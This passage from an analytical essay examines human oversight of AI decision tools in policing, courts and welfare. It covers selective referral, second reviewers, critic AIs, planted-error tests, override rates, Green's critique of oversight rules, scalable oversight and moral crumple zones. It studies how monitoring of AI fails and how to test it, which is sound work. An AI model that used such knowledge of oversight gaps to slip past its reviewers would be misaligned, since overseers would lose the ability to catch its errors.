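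Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people find it tiring to keep reconciling advice with their own judgement, and that they get a rest when the AI stays silent. But the comparison group, which received more advice, could also have been irritated by it, because on two decisions the AI recommended one good option even to people who had already chosen an equally good one. All the advice in the experiment was also correct, so accepting more of it could do no harm, whereas a system that makes police officers more willing to follow advice is an improvement only if the advice is good.

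The participants believed that the AI gave advice when its advice was likely to help, but it withheld advice at random. In a real system, the reasons for withholding advice would matter. If a risk tool gave no advice mainly on unusual cases, reviewers would get no help with the hardest ones and might wrongly conclude that the lack of advice meant low risk.

### Sending only some cases to the expert

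Selective referral does the reverse. The AI decides most cases by itself and sends the expert only those in which review is likely to pay off. A simple rule uses the AI's estimate $p$ of the chance that its advice is right. As before, $c$ is the share of errors the reviewer catches, $f$ the share of right advice they override, $w$ the harm of an error left in place and $r$ the harm of a wrongful override. If a review costs $m$ in the same units, it is worthwhile when

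$$(1-p)\,c\,w - p\,f\,r > m, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{cw - m}{cw + fr}$$

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the AI's errors and overrides a tenth of its correct advice. If each missed error and each wrong override does one unit of harm and review is free, the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 83%. The table applies this example to an AI that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases.

| AI's confidence | Cases | Right without review | Right with review |
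|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 600 | 582 | 533 |
| 86% | 300 | 258 | 253 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 74 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 860 |

Reviewing every case lowers accuracy from 90% to 86%. Having the same reviewer check only the 100 least certain cases raises it to 91.4%, with a tenth of the work. If each review counts as a twentieth of an error, the threshold for review falls to 75%. If leaving an error in place is 20 times as bad as a wrongful override, as it might be for a woman in danger, the threshold rises to 98.5% and the expert should review every case in the table.

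The calculation assumes that the reviewer is as good at difficult cases as at easy ones. Cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too, and this reviewer would have to catch at least 15% of the errors in the last group to break even. The rule also depends on the AI's confidence being lower when it is more likely to be wrong. Here, 60 errors take effect without review, 18 of them in cases where the AI's confidence was 97%. A system that relies on an outdated record can be confident and wrong, so an organisation should also send the expert a random sample of the high-confidence cases. In Britain, the cases that no person sees would count as solely automated decisions, and the legal safeguards for such decisions would apply.

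### A second reviewer

The EDPS describes two ways to apply the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks the first. In sequential review, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In parallel review, both decide without knowing the other's answer. Parallel review takes more work because both people do the whole job, but the second reviewer can't copy the first.

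Naming two reviewers can also weaken each one's sense of responsibility, because each may assume that the other is checking. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring process with two formally designated overseers. They recommend writing down what each overseer checks and what each may change.

Berger and colleagues tested a cheaper form of double review that they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case independently. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. If the AI is right with probability $a$, each person is right with probability $h$, and all their errors are independent, then

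$$\text{accuracy} = ha + h^2(1-a) + h(1-h)a$$

If the AI is right 90% of the time and each person is right 80% of the time, this method is right 92.8% of the time and needs a second person in only 26% of cases.

Real errors are less independent than that. In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, the method was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and lost in three, all from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews and did barely better than guessing. Berger and colleagues calculated these results by combining answers people had given in other studies, so nobody has yet seen how reviewers would behave if they knew that a colleague would settle any disagreement.

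The choice of tie-breaker made a large difference. Compared with using AI advice, people in the least accurate third did 17 points better with a tie-breaker from the most accurate third, but about 1 point worse with one from their own third. A police laboratory could therefore let junior examiners judge every case and save its best examiner for disagreements.

The method is worse at stopping the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the final answer was right about 12 percentage points less often than when people received the AI's advice. The method did better overall only because the AI was usually right, so it is a poor fit for an organisation that adds people mainly to catch rare and dangerous AI errors.

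### A second AI that looks for reasons to reject

A second AI can read the first one's advice and argue against it, for example by pointing out that a cited case doesn't support the point or that a newer photograph contradicts the file. This gives the reviewer a specific objection to investigate, which is easier than following a general instruction to be careful. The checks added to Maven after Minab partly work this way.

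Suppose the second AI flags 60% of wrong advice and 15% of right advice. With 1,000 cases and a first AI that is right 90% of the time, it flags 195 cases, 60 of them correctly. If the reviewer from the earlier example looks only at those 195 cases, they correct 30 errors and spoil about 13 right answers, so accuracy rises to about 91.7%. But the second AI misses 40 errors, and a reviewer may trust that advice more because it has apparently passed a test. If both AIs learned from the same data or use the same outdated file, the second AI will miss more errors.

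Everett and colleagues' trial is the closest controlled evidence, but it is not a close match, because its AI criticised the doctor's diagnoses as well as its own and the trial didn't measure the effect of the criticism separately. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors saw it and fell in 12, so an AI's arguments can also lead experts to abandon good answers.

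### Time, targets and dull work

A reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, even without breaks. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, no training or screen design will make that review thorough. The organisation has to limit each reviewer to 48 cases a day, hire more people or send fewer cases for review.

The EDPS describes two cases that show what happens otherwise. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had too many clients and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.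 Reviewers in both cases faced problems besides a lack of time, so neither case shows how much a lower caseload alone would have helped. Experiments on time pressure, such as the one in which Rosbach and colleagues had pathologists work against a countdown, don't show this either.

Software can enforce a minimum review time by disabling the approval button for, say, a minute, but the reviewer may spend that minute answering email. A stronger version keeps the button disabled until the reviewer has opened the documents the advice relies on, though the reviewer may still not read them.

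Reviewers can have enough time and still lose interest. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the task repetitive and doubted that their feedback changed anything. They also gave contradictory feedback because nobody had told them how the assistant should behave.

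For the last few weeks, the researchers let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, message students and receive comments on their feedback. The researchers also updated the assistant once, using what the tutors had written. The filter made the work less monotonous, and sharing gave the tutors a sense of community, but they still doubted that their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show reviewers where they disagree but can't supply the standard they should apply, which someone in charge has to set.

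The study measured how the tutors felt about the work, not how many errors they caught. A filter could make detection worse, because reviewers who choose the most interesting conversations miss errors in the dull ones. Assigning part of each reviewer's work at random would reduce that risk.

### Testing whether review is real

An organisation can have trained reviewers with full authority, as the law may require, and still not know whether they catch errors. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, proposes measuring the organisation, the reviewer, the AI and the reviewer's tools separately. The measures include the reviewer's knowledge and mental workload, the time taken to resolve a problem, and the AI's performance with and without oversight, which comes closest to showing whether review is worth having.

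**Planted errors.** The most direct way to test reviewers is to give them advice that the organisation knows is wrong. Airport security uses a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images and tells screeners at once whether they found them. The EDPS recommends similar tests because they also keep people alert when real errors are rare, though it gives no figures for the effect. A police force could insert a false match into an examiner's queue, as long as it removed the match before anyone acted on it.

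A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches mistakes. A reviewer who catches 10 out of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%, and one who catches 50 out of 100 could still have a rate from about 40% to 60%. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Almost any reviewer would catch a misspelt name, while a plausible match to the wrong brother would be a harder and fairer test. The test should also include correct advice, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

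Gaube and colleagues' framework helps identify why a reviewer missed an error. It covers whether the necessary information was available, whether the reviewer noticed it and interpreted it correctly, and whether they could act on it. For example, an examiner needs better files if they never had the newer photograph, but a different supervisor if they saw that the faces differed and feared the supervisor's reaction.

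The **override rate**, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is easy to calculate but also to misread. In each of these three invented offices, reviewers override 20 of 1,000 recommendations.

| Office | AI right | Overrides that were right | Errors caught | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 980 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 99.2% |
| B | 980 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 96.0% |
| C | 800 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 200 | 78.8% |

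All three offices have an override rate of 2%. Office A has good advice and careful reviewers. Office B has equally good advice, but its reviewers make it worse. Office C has poor advice, and its reviewers pick overrides no better than chance. An inspector could not tell the offices apart from the override rate alone. The rate is informative only alongside the accuracy of the advice and of the overrides.

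**Time per case.** Time records can identify reviews that were too short to be real, such as 12 seconds for a 40-page file, but they don't measure the quality of longer ones. Beck and colleagues' participants spent almost exactly as long on wrong figures as on right ones. Records of which documents a reviewer opened are more useful, as is comparing the time spent on easy and difficult cases. An officer who spends 50 seconds on every file, easy or difficult, is probably following a routine.

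**Blind re-review.** Another expert decides a sample of finished cases without seeing the AI's advice or the first decision. Suppose reviewers agreed with the AI in 97 of 100 cases, but colleagues working blind agree with it in only 85. The advice has probably changed the result in about 12 cases. A panel or later events may show whether those changes were improvements. Each re-review takes as much expert time as the original decision, so few organisations could do it for more than a small sample.

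**Outcome audits.** An audit compares decisions with what happened later. It has to include advice that reviewers accepted, because that advice contains the errors they missed. The EDPS warns that audits of samples come too late for the people already harmed and can overlook errors that affect small groups, so it recommends checking risky cases more often. The results then need weighting. If auditors check one in 10 high-risk cases and one in 100 low-risk cases, each error they find represents about 10 errors among the high-risk cases or about 100 among the low-risk cases.

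An audit can't cover outcomes that no one can observe, such as what a detained defendant would have done if released. For those decisions, a court would need comparisons like the ones in the bail studies.

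## The case for and against relying on a human reviewer

Planted errors and audits can measure how many mistakes a reviewer catches, but some people would keep a human decision-maker even if reviewers caught very few, because they want dignity, a hearing or someone to hold responsible. Others think that rules requiring a human make bad systems look safe, or that people should override accurate systems less often. They disagree most about who should be accountable for a mistake.

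### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Suppose a parole board had software that predicted reoffending better than any of its members. Many people would still object if the software's prediction kept a man in prison without anyone listening to him. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish a strong and a weaker version of this objection in *Humans in the Loop*. In the strong version, software reduces people to their data, and a human decision-maker shows them respect simply by being human. In the weaker version, the human matters because of what they do, such as considering the person's circumstances, explaining the decision and hearing a challenge to it. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky rejects the strong version as "neo-Luddite".

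The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend "role-reversible" judgment. According to a review on the law site Jotwell, the rule of law in a democracy requires that anyone who dispenses justice also be subject to the laws they apply. Software can't meet this requirement because, unlike a judge who jails people for theft, it can't be sent to prison for stealing.

A human reviewer may also make decisions more acceptable to the public. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But whether the data had been gathered for that decision or compiled by a third party mattered far more than who or what decided. An agency that buys its data may therefore gain little legitimacy by adding a reviewer.

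Finally, a human reviewer may have information that the system lacks. A program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that the patient can have a blood transfusion, while the doctor knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one. The few bail judges who outperformed the algorithm in Angelova and colleagues' study probably also relied on information it didn't have.

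These arguments support relying on some reviewers more than others. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that research on oversight usually focuses on the professional using the system, when the main question is whether the person affected can understand and challenge the decision. A Spanish officer who interviews a woman before completing the VioGén form gives her some chance to be heard, while a suspect has no such chance with an analyst who confirms a face match without meeting them.

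The strong version makes no claim about accuracy, so accuracy figures cannot refute it. Its supporters still have to decide how many extra errors they would accept, since a wrongful imprisonment also violates someone's dignity. Researchers could test the weaker version by randomly assigning people either to a human decision-maker or to a system that explains its decision, lets them correct their data and offers an appeal to a person. If the second group got as many mistakes corrected and felt equally well heard, supporters of the weaker version should accept human review only on appeal.

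### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the 2019 risk-score experiment with Yiling Chen, thinks that most oversight rules do not achieve their purpose. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Chiodo and colleagues list the three approaches he found: restricting fully automated decisions, stressing the official's discretion, and requiring meaningful human input. Green argues that people cannot do the checking these policies expect, so the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, and help agencies and suppliers avoid accountability.

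A county that would never let software decide who goes to jail might buy the same software if a rule leaves the final decision to a judge. If the judge nearly always follows the software's recommendation, the rule makes the software politically acceptable but hardly changes who goes to jail. *Loomis* partly fits this pattern, because the judge's discretion and a written warning were enough to keep a secret formula in use.

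Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this case democratically and approve or reject it. Before introducing a risk score, for example, a police force would have to test whether officers corrected enough wrong scores without overriding too many right ones, rather than just promise that officers would check them.

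Good evidence of this kind is expensive. Wang and Baiocchi's trial design, for example, needs more reviewers than most courts could supply. A strict burden of proof could therefore amount to a ban for small institutions, which would go back to unaided human judgement that nobody had to prove was better. Public approval wouldn't guarantee a good system either, since voters may like a tool that sounds tough but works badly.

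Green's claim that people cannot do the job is also too broad, because review can help when the system is bad enough. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human took part, compared with 44% when someone reviewed them. At a 93% error rate, the break-even ratio is below 0.1, so almost any reviewer would reduce errors.

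The size of the improvement is harder to believe. If the two groups of cases differed only in whether they were reviewed, the reviewers must have removed at least 94% of the false accusations, far more than reviewers usually catch in experiments. The groups probably differed in other ways too. Green could also reply that a system should not be in use if 44% of its accusations are still wrong after review.

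Green still holds his view. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him saying, about Google's bans of Gmail accounts, that overseers have a tight schedule and many cases to review. The best evidence against his view would be a field test in which ordinary reviewers with ordinary caseloads caught enough planted errors to exceed the break-even ratio. Supporters of oversight rules should move towards his view if reviewers keep failing such tests and agencies keep using the rules to justify buying the systems.

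### Trust in a reviewer nobody has tested

Green's argument depends partly on the promise of a human reassuring people, and there is good evidence that it does. In-Mind reports that a growing number of studies have found people are more comfortable with AI when a human is involved. People assume that a human will catch mistakes, consider their circumstances, explain the decision and answer for it. A purely symbolic human role may be enough to reassure them, much as a picture of a credit card makes paying by phone feel familiar.

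Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at Oxford, made the same point on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in 2026. He added that trust is a good predictor of whether people will use a system, so companies and governments have a reason to advertise the human reviewer. If the reviewer can't oversee the system effectively, people's trust in it is misplaced. Chiodo and colleagues cite research suggesting that adding a human increases the use of AI but may reduce its accuracy.

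Some of these studies asked people to imagine future uses of AI, so a defendant facing a real bail decision might react differently. The effect may also be rational. A patient who has never heard of automation bias may reasonably expect a doctor's signature to mean that the doctor checked.

An experiment could show how much this should worry regulators. Researchers could tell two groups that a trained official reviews every decision, and tell only the second group that the official caught just 3 of 20 planted errors. If the second group trusted the system much less, agencies could prevent most of the false reassurance by publishing their test results. If both groups trusted it equally, Green would have a stronger case for stopping agencies from adopting a system until they had shown that review works.

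### Nine jobs for the human in the loop

Crootof and colleagues object that lawmakers add a human to decisions without specifying what the person is there to do, though they take no side on whether a human should decide. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that people handle unusual cases better than software does, and so adds a person. But the combination creates problems that neither had alone, such as automation bias and fading skill.

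They identify nine roles, and one person may have several. The table adds what each role seems to require.

| Role | What the person is there to do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors or bias, or fit the decision to the case | Evidence of mistakes and the power to change the result |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Working controls and regular practice |
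| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Insight into how the system reached it |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect | Contact with that person |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Power, information, judgement and time |
| Stand-in | Show that the institution did something | To be present |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Freedom from speed targets |
| Warm body | Keep a human in work | A job |
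| Interface | Help people use the system | Skill in explaining it |

These roles can conflict. An official who only explains decisions doesn't need the power to change them, but the person affected may assume the official has it. A court might hire more reviewers to slow a system, then set them targets that remove the delay. Crootof and colleagues criticise the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act for mixing error correction with the protection of dignity, using rules modelled on product safety. An inspector can test whether a reviewer catches faulty outputs, but that test doesn't show whether the people affected felt respected.

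Crootof and colleagues want the law to state the human reviewer's role and then regulate the whole system around it, including the screen, the training, the staffing and the organisation. Their models are the rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. If lawmakers don't want to choose a role, they could make the system's designer declare one. Few designers would admit that the person is there to take the blame, so Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter regulation for designers who justify their description of the role well, and penalties for those whose description is misleading.

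Stating a reviewer's role in law doesn't ensure that the reviewer can perform it. A law could assign bail judges to correct an algorithm's errors, and most judges might still make its decisions worse. The proposal to state the reviewer's role therefore works best alongside Green's, because the stated role determines what an agency has to prove. The proposal would be much less appealing if agencies that designed for a stated role did no better at it than agencies that had simply added a person.

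### Fewer overrides where the AI is better

A wrongful override can keep a defendant in jail who would have returned to court, or send a woman in danger home without protection. An institution that knows its reviewers do more harm than good, but lets them continue, is choosing those harms. On this view, officials aren't entitled to make worse decisions about other people's lives just because they are human.

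Alex Miller argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2018 for replacing people with algorithms to reduce bias. Price, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, has written that doctors will make many mistakes and often won't improve on medical AI, a view Crootof jokingly calls "techno-utopian". In security and law, the strongest support for using algorithms in place of people comes from the bail study in which 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Green also accepts that some decisions can be made mainly by algorithms.

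Institutions can reduce overrides and still keep the reviewer. A court could let judges depart from a score only if they identified a relevant fact that the system didn't have. An agency could allow overrides only when the AI is uncertain. It could also allow them only in the direction where a mistake does less harm, as VioGén's rules already do.

The main objection is that a "more accurate" AI may be accurate about the wrong outcome, as Imai and colleagues argued about bail scores. High average accuracy can also obscure a disastrous error. A list of 1,000 targets that is 99.9% correct would still be unacceptable if its one error were the school at Minab. Bainbridge's warning about fading skill also applies to reviewers who seldom override the AI.

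Much of the evidence for this view and for Green's comes from AI far weaker than today's, in 2026. Green and Chen's experiment dates from 2019, Green's survey dates from 2021, and Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis stops in mid-2023. Stronger AI raises the break-even ratio a reviewer has to beat. According to In-Mind, people also find it harder to tell right outputs from wrong ones as systems become more advanced. But current language models, unlike a risk score from 2019, can cite sources and answer a reviewer's questions, so experiments with scores may underestimate what a reviewer can do with a better tool.

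People who want fewer overrides should still make an exception for any field where reviewers beat the break-even ratio with current AI, after errors are weighted by the harm they do. Supporters of wide discretion should give it up where most overrides are wrong and the correct ones prevent little harm.

### Checking work you could not have done

Chiodo and colleagues note a more basic doubt, that people may be unable to supervise systems that are better than they are at the task. AI safety researchers study this problem under the name "scalable oversight." People's ability to supervise such systems depends largely on whether checking the system's work is easier than doing the task themselves.

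An expert can check what an AI system found but not, in practice, what it missed. Suppose an AI reads a 10,000-page case file and reports that two witness statements contradict each other. A lawyer who would never have found the contradiction can confirm it by reading two pages. If the AI reports no contradictions, the lawyer would have to read the whole file to be sure, which would take more than 300 hours at two minutes a page.

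Forecasts are difficult to check. A parole board can confirm a prisoner's age and record, but it can't look up whether he will reoffend, so its members can check a prediction only by making their own. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the AI is right in 69% of their disagreements about a yes-or-no question. If the AI is right 98% of the time, that rises to 92%, and disagreement alone gives the person little reason to override it.

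Institutions can sometimes replace a hard check with an easier one. An examiner may be worse than the software at comparing faces, but a detective can find out whether the suspect was 300 miles away at the time of the crime. An officer who can't judge how software ranked 1,000 targets can still check the date of each photograph. These checks use different evidence from the AI's, so the reviewer doesn't need to be better at the AI's task. But they catch only some errors. For example, even a current photograph won't show who is inside a building.

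Researchers could give experts work from increasingly capable AI systems, with known errors in it, and measure what share of the errors they catch. If the share holds steady when experts use sources or a second AI, doubters should accept expert review for that task. If the share falls as the systems improve, defenders of review should limit it to the parts that people can check independently.

### Who takes the blame

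Elish's "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019) protects the technology at the expense of its nearest operator, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Crootof and colleagues add that the moral crumple zone also shields the people who designed, bought or deployed the system, who may have been better able to prevent the accident.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. No instrument showed them the level of cooling water directly, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic faults but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the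 operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their actions as the whole cause.

In a more recent example, the US Navy destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017, and ten sailors died. Steering control had passed between stations without the crew realising, partly because the on-screen notice was so small. According to Crootof and colleagues, the Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system.

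*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to decision support. If a medical chatbot recommends a drug that the patient should not take, people blame the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake. Better technology may strengthen this tendency. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that automation reduces total errors but increases the share attributable to humans. Suppose machine errors fall from 60 to 10 and human errors from 40 to 30. Total errors fall from 100 to 40, but the human share rises from 40% to 75%. Keating calls this automation bias, but the share would rise even if nobody trusted the machine too much.

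Experiments partly support Elish. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports asking 1,801 people about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as rejecting loan applicants from a protected group. The story did not show which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined being that human themselves.

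The difference seemed to arise because the participants saw the AI as less free to act. They may have been right, since an employee can usually question a recommendation or refuse to follow it. An experiment could show that the blame was misplaced only if the human in its story clearly could not have prevented the error.

Other studies have had mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one in which people blamed the automated driver less when it and a human driver had both erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. Blame can also shift as more evidence comes out. Boeing at first blamed the pilots for two 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people. Investigators then found faults in the aircraft's design and in the information given to pilots, and the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

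The reply to Elish is that a named decision-maker has a reason to check the AI's advice. Without one, officials could hand difficult choices to an algorithm and blame it for the result. Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture said on the Oxford podcast that having someone accountable is central to the "social covenant" between people and the businesses they rely on. Crootof and colleagues agree that holding a reviewer responsible can be legitimate, provided the reviewer has the power, information, judgement and time to decide.

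A simple calculation shows why that condition matters. Let $e$ be the chance that the advice is wrong, $c$ the chance that a check would reveal the error, $q$ the chance that someone would later trace a missed error to the reviewer, $L$ the penalty and $m$ the cost of checking. A reviewer who cares only about the penalty has a reason to check if

$$e \times c \times q \times L > m$$

Suppose a brief has a 10% chance of containing an invented case, looking up the citations would reveal it 95% of the time, and a court would otherwise notice it half the time and fine the lawyer $5,000. Checking then saves an average of about $240 in fines, which is worthwhile if it takes $150 of the lawyer's time. Suppose instead that a reviewer has only a misleading file, and checking it would reveal an error 1% of the time. If the other numbers stay the same, checking saves an average of $2.50. The fine would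 have to exceed $300,000 to justify spending $150 on the check, and the reviewer would still miss 99% of the errors.

Sanctions on lawyers are fair in most cases because a lawyer can look up a citation, though the threat of sanctions doesn't deter everyone. At Minab, the errors began with people other than the commander who approved the target, so punishing only that commander would fit Elish's account. But the Pentagon has not publicly held anyone responsible, so the immediate problem may be that nobody takes the blame.

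Accountability can also make reviewers more cautious without making them better at finding errors, as seems to have happened with the bail judges who faced re-election.

When a reviewer loses control, responsibility does not necessarily pass to someone else. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 274 people oversaw a simulated drone while an AI left them six, four, two or one of six possible actions. It reports that these limits did not change how responsible participants considered the AI or its developer. An institution that narrows a reviewer's choices may therefore need to state who takes over the responsibility.

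A trial could test both positions by making some reviewers sign their decisions and answer for missed errors while others stay anonymous. Half of each group would have enough time, good evidence and the power to change the result, and the other half would not. If signing helped even the poorly equipped reviewers tell wrong advice from right, Elish's supporters should concede part of their case. If the poorly equipped reviewers who signed caught no more errors than those who stayed anonymous, or only rejected more advice, right and wrong alike, those who defend having a named decision-maker should stop holding people responsible for checks they cannot make.
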